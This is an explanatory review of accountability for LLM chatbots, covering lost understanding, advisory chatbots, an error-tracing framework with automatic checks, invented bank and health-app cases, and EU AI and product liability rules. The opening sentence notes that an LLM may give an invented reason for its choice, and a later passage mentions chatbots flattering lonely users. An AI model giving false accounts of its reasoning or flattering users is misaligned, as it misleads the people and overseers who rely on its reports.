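Unlike the supply robot, which could report the explicit rule it had followed, an LLM may give an invented reason for its choice. Its log can still show which pages it opened and what instructions it had, so for now an investigator should give more weight to the log than to the explanation.

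### What people may lose when the answers are right

Even an accurate chatbot with a responsible company behind it could leave its users worse off in one respect. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that people who rely on correct answers from LLMs may lose their grasp of why those answers are correct. A student can reliably learn from a textbook that some infinite numbers exist, but only someone who follows the proof can justify the claim.

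Hila expects people to have less incentive to work through a problem as models improve, and calls this the AI-performance-reasoning trade-off. Each person who relies on a model instead saves time, but if enough people do this, fewer can spot mistakes or improve the standards of their profession, and LLMs have less new human reasoning to learn from. Lower standards then become normal, and newcomers adopt them.

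Hila proposes norms at three levels. Individuals should learn what LLMs are good for and resist the quick answer when they need to understand something. Institutions such as libraries and employers should set and teach standards of good use. The third level is binding rules, which could include workplace bans on harmful uses, behaviour built into the models, and laws for sensitive settings such as schools.

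The individual level seems the weakest, because it relies on the self-control that a convenient tool undermines. An institution can do more. For example, a hospital could have trainees write down a diagnosis before they see the model's. This might reduce accuracy somewhat, since doctors who answered first scored slightly lower in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

Hila makes an argument but does not measure how much understanding people lose, and allows that a decline in reliable knowledge could give people new reasons to think for themselves. Good use of LLMs could also improve learning. Hila's claim that LLMs only pass on what people have already justified no longer fits systems that find new results. But these systems make the worry about lost understanding more serious, because they can produce a correct result before anyone understands it.

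Bertina and Shakeri discuss people who turn to chatbots for personal advice because chatbots are cheap, always available and apparently free of judgement. They call the result "advisory intimacy without a subject". The user seems to have a caring adviser, but that adviser is not a single person or institution that could answer for the advice as a human counsellor would. They describe four illusions: that the user now understands the problem, that the advice is neutral, that there is a caring relationship, and that someone is in control and responsible.

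Bertina and Shakeri say that much of their theory is still hypothesis, but some of it has experimental support. They cite research in which people thought they knew how a zip worked until they had to explain it, and a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations but predicted its decisions badly. In another study, by Howe and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns above the columnists' own, yet most still preferred to take their own problems to a human. Users can evidently value a chatbot's advice without mistaking it for a counsellor.

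Suppose someone follows a chatbot's advice to leave a partner and regrets it. If a human counsellor had given that advice, they could go back to the counsellor, who would have to face them, or complain to a professional body. The chatbot would probably apologise, and the company might never hear about it. The families suing OpenAI found somebody to hold to account, but their cases were about deaths, and a bad decision about a relationship rarely produces a loss that a court would consider.

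### Have people always relied on experts and instruments?

Hila accepts the obvious reply that nobody understands most of what they depend on. Commuters cross bridges without knowing structural engineering, and engineers use equations that other people worked out.

A commuter who doesn't understand how a bridge works can still safely rely on it, because engineers understand it and because organisations and legal bodies enforce the standards. Instruments are even easier to rely on, since a thermometer does one job and its owner can compare it with another thermometer. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

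In one conversation that Erdal studied, a user asked for the words of a hymn and the chatbot produced seven verses, with nothing in their style to show that they were not from the hymn. Schlangen points out that a search engine leads readers to sources with reputations of their own, while a model that answers from its training does not show them. Chatbots that provide links partly solve this problem, if the reader opens the links and the pages support the answer.

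People can reasonably rely on a chatbot's answer about a subject they don't understand if someone who does understand it still vouches for the answer. A patient, for example, can use a chatbot without learning medicine if doctors have tested it and keep checking it. But if the doctors also lose the ability to judge its answers, the patient can no longer rely on their checks.

The comparison is less convincing for intimate advice. No profession can certify that a particular person should end their marriage, and a person who ends one may have to explain the decision to a partner and children, who will not accept a chatbot's recommendation as a reason. Löschke thinks an AI's advice should be one of a person's reasons and never replace the others, which would at least leave the person with an explanation of their own.

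## A design for tracing and correcting errors

The user who received three dead links from a chatbot got apologies, but no explanation that could help anyone fix the fault. To do better, a company would have to record what its system did, give somebody the authority to change it, and be ready to pay customers back. Chaturvedi and colleagues end their review of research on LLM accountability with such a design, the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF).

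### What researchers have studied

The team searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026. The search produced 4,512 records, and after removing duplicates and screening the rest in stages, they kept 122 studies. They also analysed 12 regulations, standards and similar documents. They divide accountability into five dimensions:

- Disclosure and justification: can the people who chose the model, its data and its instructions explain those choices?
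- Oversight: can a person question an output and overrule it?
- Organisation and governance: is it clear who decides what, and where to send a problem?
- Moral and professional duty: do the doctors, bankers or officials who use the system still answer for their decisions, or do they leave that to the software?
- Enforcement and redress: does somebody investigate failures, penalise those responsible and put things right for the people harmed?

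The studies focus most on oversight and disclosure and least on enforcement and redress. The search may have contributed to this result. The team searched for words such as "oversight", "audit" and "governance", but not "redress", "liability" or "compensation". The five databases also leave out most law reviews, which publish much of the work on liability.

The gap is probably real among engineers, though. The review found that the methods closest to the model are the most mature. Keeping logs and retrieving documents before answering are standard practice, but researchers have tested human review mostly in simulations and have seldom evaluated what organisations do after an AI system fails.

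### The four layers

LAAF sorts an organisation's records into four layers, starting with those closest to the model.

| Layer | What it records | Who answers for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The model's version, training data and known risks | The provider, and any firm that trained the model further | The documents describe the model at release, but the system has changed since |
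| Application logic | The model's instructions, the documents it retrieved and the results of automatic checks | The application's developer and the deployer | A confident error passes the checks |
| Human oversight | Who reviewed an output, what they changed and why | The deployer and the professional who did the review | Overloaded reviewers approve whatever they see |
| Governance and redress | Roles, audits, incidents and remedies | The deployer | A committee meets but never changes a decision |

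In every layer, the records should let an investigator reconstruct each important decision and find the person who made it. Someone must also monitor the system after launch. A deployer can impose these rules on its own staff, but not on the provider. If the provider won't explain a change to its model, the deployer can only rely on its contract or the law, or switch to another model. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability fails most often at this boundary between deployer and provider.

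### Two automatic checks

An organisation can't correct an error that nobody has noticed, so the second layer includes automatic checks. The review illustrates two of them with a clinical question.

For the first check, the system puts the same question to the model ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Suppose the groups contain 7, 2 and 1 answers. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

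H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat an entropy of 0.80 as evidence of hallucination and report that it is about 73% of the maximum for three groups. But it is only 35% of the maximum for ten answers, so a deployer would have to use its own data to find the level that suggests hallucination.

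This check detects uncertainty, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that open models repeated in all 15 extra attempts at a trivia or science question. They measured how well the entropy check ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The check scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors.

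Larger models made fewer varying errors but no fewer consistent ones. The models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current systems, but a method that detects errors by looking for variation will still miss consistent ones. Adding evidence from a second model improved detection, much as a second model reduced wrong legal citations in Demir's experiment. When one model was consistently wrong about a question, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

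The second check compares an answer with documents that the organisation trusts, such as clinical guidelines. If the guidelines support three of an answer's four claims, the answer scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, the system flags it and sends it to a reviewer. This check can catch a consistent error if the right document exists and the system finds it. But if every claim counts equally, an answer with 20 claims can include three unsupported ones and still pass with 0.85, even if one of the three is the dose of a medicine.

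Choosing the threshold means deciding how many errors to let through. In a hypothetical example, an assistant writes 1,000 replies a day and 50 of them are wrong. At a threshold of 0.85, the check flags 40 of the wrong replies and 160 good ones. At 0.70, it flags 25 wrong replies and 35 good ones. The lower threshold saves the company 140 reviews a day, or seven hours' work at three minutes each, but its customers receive 15 more wrong replies. LAAF therefore requires a written justification for the threshold and someone who is accountable for it.

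### An invented complaint to a bank

The following case is invented. A bank uses an LLM to draft replies to customers' emails about mortgages, and an employee approves each draft. A customer who owes £200,000 asks how much she can repay early without a charge. The reply says 20% a year, so she repays £30,000. The limit for her mortgage is 10%, or £20,000, and the bank charges her £300, which is 3% of the £10,000 above the limit. She complains about the charge.

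The complaints team looks up the email in the log and finds the model's version, the passage the model had retrieved, and the name of the employee who approved the draft. Both automatic checks had passed, because the model had given the same answer every time and the retrieved passage supported it. The passage came from the opening of the bank's policy, which gives the general limit of 20%, but a later paragraph sets a limit of 10% for mortgages taken out since 2024.

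The log also records two changes made shortly before the customer received her reply on 12 March. On 2 March, the software firm that built the assistant began shortening retrieved documents to save money. On 9 March, the provider released a new version of the model. To find the cause, the bank's engineers put her question to the old and new versions, each with the full document and with the shortened one.

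| Model version | Full document | Shortened document |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Correct limit | Wrong limit, with a note telling the employee to check for exceptions |
| New | Correct limit | Wrong limit, with no note |

Each change had looked harmless. An employee using the old version would have found the exception by following the note, and the new version was right when it had full documents.

The employee had approved the draft in 40 seconds. The team checks the target for the job and finds that it was 600 replies in a working day of seven and a half hours, which allows 45 seconds each. The quick approval therefore doesn't show that the employee was careless. The operations manager had set the target and had also signed a waiver that let new model versions go live without testing, so the manager has to explain both decisions to the bank's risk committee.

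The bank restores the full documents, ends the waiver and lowers the target. It refunds the £300, then searches the log for other customers who received the same wrong limit. It finds 85 and refunds the 12 who paid a charge, without waiting for them to complain. The bank may try to recover the money from the software firm, but the customers don't have to work out which company was at fault.

Much of this depends on what the bank chose to log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) discusses a similar hypothetical bank and observes that companies often scatter such information across configuration files, testing tools and emails. It proposes a single chronological log that includes people's decisions as well as technical events. An approval or waiver would have its own entry, naming the person who gave it and stating their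 reasons and any limits on its scope.

The log also has to resist tampering. In the proposed design, each entry carries a code that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later alters an entry, the codes no longer match. A company that controlled the whole log could still rewrite it and recalculate every code, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring it to an outside timestamping service. They have built a small working version, but leave to future research whether such logs change how people behave.

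Even a perfect log records only the order of events. The bank had to run its experiment to show that the two changes had together caused the error, and it could not have run it if the provider had already withdrawn the old version.

### Failures that no single firm can trace

The invented case involves a provider, a deployer (the bank) and an integrator, the software firm that connected the model to the bank's documents. The provider did not know that the integrator had shortened the documents, and the integrator had tested the change only with the old model. The bank could see the wrong answer but could not have explained it without information from both the provider and the integrator.

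Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call it a "cascade" when such effects build up as one component feeds into another. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside firm's software classifies this as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to match. The employee ends up with a formal report on file after mentioning a stressful moment.

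Testing the language model alone would miss this problem because it would leave out the database and the classifier. Testing the finished chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not which component caused it. Publishing the model's weights would not solve this either, since the software around the model could remain hidden. Neumann and Singh expect the problem to grow with AI agents, which can choose their tools while they work, so the chain may differ from one task to the next.

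Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades cause harm. But there is experimental evidence that separate firms' choices can interact. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained three small models on examples of breaking social norms and found that standing instructions could suppress the resulting behaviour or bring it out. If one firm trains a model and another writes its instructions, neither firm's tests will necessarily predict how the finished system behaves.

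Explanations can also get worse along the chain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a developer that must explain each of its system's predictions but cannot examine the models it bought. The developer has to base its explanations on its suppliers' explanations, and accuracy can fall at each step.

Firms could make tracing easier without handing over confidential records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each firm publish signed references to its log entries, with version numbers and a few other harmless details. In the invented case, these references would let the bank compare the dates of both changes with the date of the complaint. The bank would still need each firm's cooperation to run the experiment, so the contracts should require advance notice of changes and continued access to old versions.

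### Does the reviewer really review?

LAAF relies heavily on human review, which Chaturvedi and colleagues warn can become a formality. The best evidence on whether such review works comes from medicine, where software now drafts many clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a result showing that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers were clearly correcting errors rather than just signing the notes, although the notes came from speech recognition, which makes different mistakes from an LLM.

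Other studies have also found that clinicians edit AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed details such as names, doses and test results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reported that in hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, almost all drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them, and clinicians made little use of the drafts.

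Reviewers still miss errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of six doctors removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't on the page. The same study found six omissions in 50 drafts. But doctors writing their own notes on those cases left out the same items 58% of the time, so the missing details may not have mattered much.

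Careful review also takes time. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with a hundred AI-drafted letters to sign would need seven and a half hours. Clinicians can usually compare the draft with what they remember from meeting the patient, but the bank employee would have to look up the customer's mortgage.

Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest monitoring how long reviews take and how often reviewers overrule the system. A review of a few seconds is a warning sign, but a low rate of overruling could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. An employer could find out which by occasionally planting known errors in drafts and counting how often reviewers catch them, while making sure none of the errors reach a customer.

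### Who can read the log?

A log detailed enough to explain an error can also expose the people in it. Emails about mortgages may mention debts, illness or divorce. The recorded times that helped clear the bank employee could also help a manager discipline slow workers. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible, restricting access to the log and logging each time someone inspects it.

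The bank could protect customers by storing only a code calculated from each message. That would be enough to confirm that the complainant's copy of the email was genuine, but not to find the other 85 customers. To find them, the bank has to keep the text, or at least a usable summary, for as long as complaints are likely to arrive. Keeping it in a separate store with tighter access and a fixed deletion date would be a reasonable compromise.

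The log also belongs to the company that may have to answer for the error. The bank in the example investigated itself honestly, but another bank might tell the customer it had found nothing wrong, and she could not check. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was. Logging therefore helps the person harmed only if a court or regulator can demand the records and draw conclusions when they are missing. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

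### What voluntary standards add

Two widely used frameworks can help organisations set up this work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At the bank, governing would include deciding who can approve a new model version. Mapping would identify the customers whom a wrong answer could hurt, measuring would estimate how often that happens, and managing would mean acting on the results. A companion document from 2024 suggests actions for twelve risks of generative AI, including "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination.

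ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles, impact assessments, data and supplier relationships. An independent body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, which gives customers more assurance than the organisation's own word. But certification applies to the management system, so a certified bank can still send a customer the wrong limit. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the evidence on adoption as thin.

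Voluntary standards can have indirect legal force. Government buyers can require them, state laws can refer to them, and a court might use them to decide what a careful company would have done. In *Walters*, only OpenAI's expert gave evidence about such a standard, which helped OpenAI. But a company that ignores a voluntary framework faces no penalty under it, and a customer can't use it to claim £300.

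Their content can also change with the government of the day. NIST is revising its framework, and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### An untested design

Nobody has yet shown that LAAF works. Chaturvedi and colleagues call it a synthesis of the research and make no claim that it is effective. In their comparison with 14 other frameworks, only LAAF meets all seven criteria, but they chose the criteria and did the scoring. LAAF also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. An AI agent may complete a payment before anyone can review it, so it would need spending limits, approval in advance and a way to reverse its actions. A small clinic may not have enough staff to fill all of LAAF's roles.

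The framework is also weak when people object to a rule rather than an error. A log showing that the bank had followed its policy perfectly would not help a customer who thought the early repayment charge unfair. Nor would a log help someone harmed by an error that the chosen threshold was bound to let through. Chaturvedi and colleagues accept that a case with complete records and a disputed rule would count against their design.

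They suggest an easy first test, asking which layer would have stopped each known failure. This can't prove what would have happened, but it is revealing in Jake Moffatt's case. Better checks in the second layer might have caught the chatbot's false statement about refunds. But tracing the error was never the main difficulty, because Air Canada had acknowledged it before the case began and Moffatt still needed a tribunal's order to get the refund.

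## European rules on AI duties and defective products

Moffatt won his refund under a general rule about careless statements that would also have applied to a human adviser. The European Union has written rules with AI in mind. The AI Act sets out what companies must do before any harm occurs, and public authorities enforce it. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product.

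The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. A directive requires each state to pass its own matching law, and not all states have done so.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind ChatGPT and Claude, must keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. In the invented bank case, these rules would have entitled the software firm to up-to-date documentation for the new model, but not to a warning before the switch.

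Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or because it helps keep such a product safe.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an LLM-based tool to rank job applicants, which is a listed use. The tool's provider must make it suitably accurate, state its accuracy in the instructions and build in automatic logging. It must also design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The supermarket, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It must also assign oversight to someone with the necessary training, authority and support.

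If the supermarket rejects an applicant, she can ask it to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation covers decisions that rely on most of the listed high-risk systems and seriously affect the person. It makes the supermarket legally answerable to her, but does not entitle her to a different decision.

Some of these duties are vague on important points. The Act sets no figure for suitable accuracy, and a system's average accuracy in the provider's tests may not match its accuracy for the supermarket's own applicants. The oversight rule sets no minimum review time, so a recruiter with 45 seconds per application might formally comply without overseeing the system effectively.

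### Most everyday chatbots are not high-risk

The classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and not in another.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot answers questions about refunds | No | Customer service is not on the list |
| A search engine summarises what websites say about a company | No | Search is not on the list |
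| A lawyer looks for precedents with a chatbot | No | The list covers research tools for judges, not for lawyers |
| A teenager confides in a general chatbot | No | Companionship is not on the list |
| A bank drafts emails about early repayment | No | The list covers judging whether someone is creditworthy |
| An employer ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| An app advises patients on their medicines | Usually | Medical device law usually requires an outside check |

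Almost all the chatbots in the court cases above would therefore escape the duties on accuracy, logging and oversight, and no rule in the Act requires an ordinary chatbot's answers to be right. Chatbots do face lighter transparency rules, including a duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, though it is unclear whether that would cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely user.

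If a company makes a general chatbot high-risk by giving it a listed purpose, such as marking students' exams, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This could ease the problem that Chaturvedi and colleagues identify at the boundary between provider and deployer. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

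### The amended dates

The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, mainly by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Some 2026 research, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the original start date for these duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, including the one on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
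| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date did not change, and National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right depends on the high-risk classification, which has no effect until December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant probably cannot use it.

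Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make a system safer. LLM products change so often that many may lose the exemption anyway, but companies and regulators could disagree about whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

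The Omnibus also softened a rule on staff training. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A forum with the power to ask

The Act's main forum for large providers is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models and most products whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI in very large search engines, which would include Google's AI Overviews. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as an airline's chatbot that runs on another firm's model.

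Under the Omnibus, when the Office investigates a product it supervises, it can order the company to explain its system and keep its records. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU and question staff there. A company that refuses a binding order faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches. This process includes all three of Bovens's stages: an account, questions, and a judgement with possible consequences. However, the Office has few duties to enforce for an ordinary chatbot.

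In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute describes the first months of enforcement. The Commission asked several companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is still too weak.

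### Software as a product

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, who need a separate law for that. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, a point still disputed in the American lawsuits against OpenAI. The directive covers free chatbots that a company supplies as part of its business, but not open-source software that people share outside any business.

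A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, given how the maker presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would help a company less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

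The Directive also answers Matthias's worry about machines that change after they leave the factory. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. It also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. But Matthias's stranded executive would still get nothing, because a missed meeting is not one of the harms that the Directive covers. It covers:

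- death and personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor recognises
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves, and neither does damage to reputation.

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules, but a later update that substantially modifies it may make it a new product. Such an update must generally change what the product does in a way the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also increase or change the danger. Courts will have to decide which new model versions meet that test.

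### Which countries have passed a law?

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft bills in only about a third of them. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

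Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows uneven progress in central and south-eastern Europe.

The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has passed a law to implement it. A court should interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as it can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for missing the deadline. But someone injured by an app in Austria could still face a harder case than someone injured by the same app in Germany.

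### A health assistant gives wrong advice

The following case is invented. In January 2027, a company launches an app in Germany that gives patients advice about their medicines. A patient named Lena uploads her medical records, which include a page about her mother. The app's LLM mixes up the two women. It leaves out the blood thinner Lena takes and lists her mother's epilepsy as Lena's.

In March, Lena asks what to take for a sore knee, and the app recommends ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners. A week later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. She loses €5,000 in wages and pays €1,000 towards her treatment.

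Lena could first complain to a public authority. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) notes that software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so existing medical device law would probably apply to the app. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply, because they start for medical devices only in August 2028. Even then, they would apply to this app only if its design had changed significantly since its launch.

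If they did apply, the authority, not Lena, would have to establish that the company had broken them. It could order the company to correct or withdraw the app and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That might protect future patients, but Lena would receive none of the money. The Act would not give her a right to an explanation either, because that right covers decisions about people in listed uses, and the app only gave her advice.

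For compensation, Lena has to sue under the German law that carries out the Directive.

| What the case turns on | Who has to prove it | What makes it easier for Lena | What the company can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Lena | Hospital records and payslips | Some of the loss had another cause |
| Defect | Lena | Access to the company's evidence, and presumptions | The app was as safe as people could expect |
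| Causal link | Lena | A presumption, if this defect typically causes this kind of harm | She would have bled anyway |
| Carelessness | Nobody | She doesn't need to show any | Having been careful is no defence |

Lena has screenshots of the advice and a letter from her doctor. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in a form she can understand. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective unless the company proves that it was not.

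The court must make the same presumption if Lena shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The Directive gives the example of missing logs that the law requires. The delay to the AI Act therefore also affects compensation, because a victim can't use a breach of the Act's logging duty to establish a defect until that duty applies.

Suppose the company hands over test results showing that the LLM confused the patient with a relative in 8 of 2,000 summaries (0.4%). The company argues that no software is perfect and that a tired doctor might do worse. Lena replies that patients rely on the app to know which medicines are theirs, and that the company knew about the error. The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so the judge must make the choice that Zhao's plan left open. Lena seems to have the better argument, because confusing two people's medicines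 is an obvious danger and the company could have asked her to confirm the list.

If the evidence were less clear, she could rely on another presumption. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury, without having to explain how an LLM works.

The company's remaining defences look weak. Its terms of use can't exclude liability. It could avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but its own tests had found it. If the defect lay in another firm's model, both firms could be liable, and Lena could claim the full amount from either. This spares the victim much of the problem of many hands, because the firms have to divide the liability between themselves. The court could still reduce her compensation if she was careless.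 If it found her 25% to blame for ignoring the warning in the ibuprofen packet, she would receive €4,500 of her €6,000, plus any compensation for pain that German law allows.

### Is bad advice a defect or just information?

The company's best argument may be that its app gave Lena information, because the Directive covers software but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held, under the old rules, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

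Lena can answer that a newspaper prints what a person wrote, whereas the app processed her records and got them wrong, which seems more like a software failure than bad journalism. This answer is less convincing when a general chatbot gets a question about ibuprofen wrong, since a reader could have found the same mistake in a magazine. But the Directive names AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs, and many chatbots only produce text when they run. If every answer counted as information, the law would have little practical effect on chatbots. Courts have not yet decided when a wrong answer counts as information and when it counts as a software failure.

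### The same error without an injury

Suppose instead that Lena never takes the ibuprofen. She drives a delivery van for a living, and the app tells her to stop driving because of her supposed epilepsy. She loses €2,000 before a doctor corrects the mistake. The defect is the same, but she has no claim under the Directive because her loss is purely financial.

In another version, she sends the app's summary to a new employer, who concludes that she hid a serious illness and tells others in the trade. The Directive again does not cover the resulting harm to her reputation. If the episode led to depression diagnosed by a doctor, she might have a claim for that injury, though causation would be harder to prove.

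The limit exists because product liability protects people's safety. Financial losses can also spread much further than injuries. One wrong answer about a company could cost thousands of investors money, and a maker who had to compensate them all, even without being careless, might be unable to get insurance. The Directive leaves other national claims intact, so Lena could sue for breach of contract over the lost work. She could use data protection law, or the kind of law the publishers used in Munich, for the damage to her reputation. But the Directive's rules on evidence would not help her with these claims.

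The limit on no-fault liability matters more when AI agents spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people who sued over AI under national fault rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, so that the victim did not have to prove the link.

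The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, stating in its work programme for that year that it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The proposal would have done less for ordinary chatbot users than the later debate suggests. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, so it excluded airline chatbots and search summaries. The proposal also would not have created new kinds of compensation. German negligence law does not usually compensate for purely financial loss, so Lena would still have had to rely on her contract to recover the €2,000. The proposal might have helped her more with the damage to her reputation.

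### Too costly or too narrow?

Businesses object that these rules cost too much, and lawmakers accepted part of that objection for the AI Act. The Omnibus attributes a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Some delay is fair, since a company can't easily test a product against an unfinished standard. But waiting hurts the people these systems judge, such as rejected job applicants, who have to do without the new protections until December 2027.

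Small firms have their own worries about strict liability. Januschewsky, a self-employed communications consultant who is about to test an email app with outside users, argues that the Directive matters more than the AI Act for small software makers. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice aimed at insurance brokers, warns that existing business policies may not cover the new risks. The Directive's one concession to small firms is that a larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree not to recover its losses from them. They must still compensate anyone they injure. That seems right, because otherwise the injured person would pay for the defect, while the maker can test the product, insure it and raise the price.

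Consumer groups still consider the protection too narrow. *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomes the revised Directive. But BEUC criticised the 2022 liability proposal for making consumers prove a company's fault, which it considered nearly impossible with opaque AI systems. Restoring that proposal unchanged would not meet this objection.

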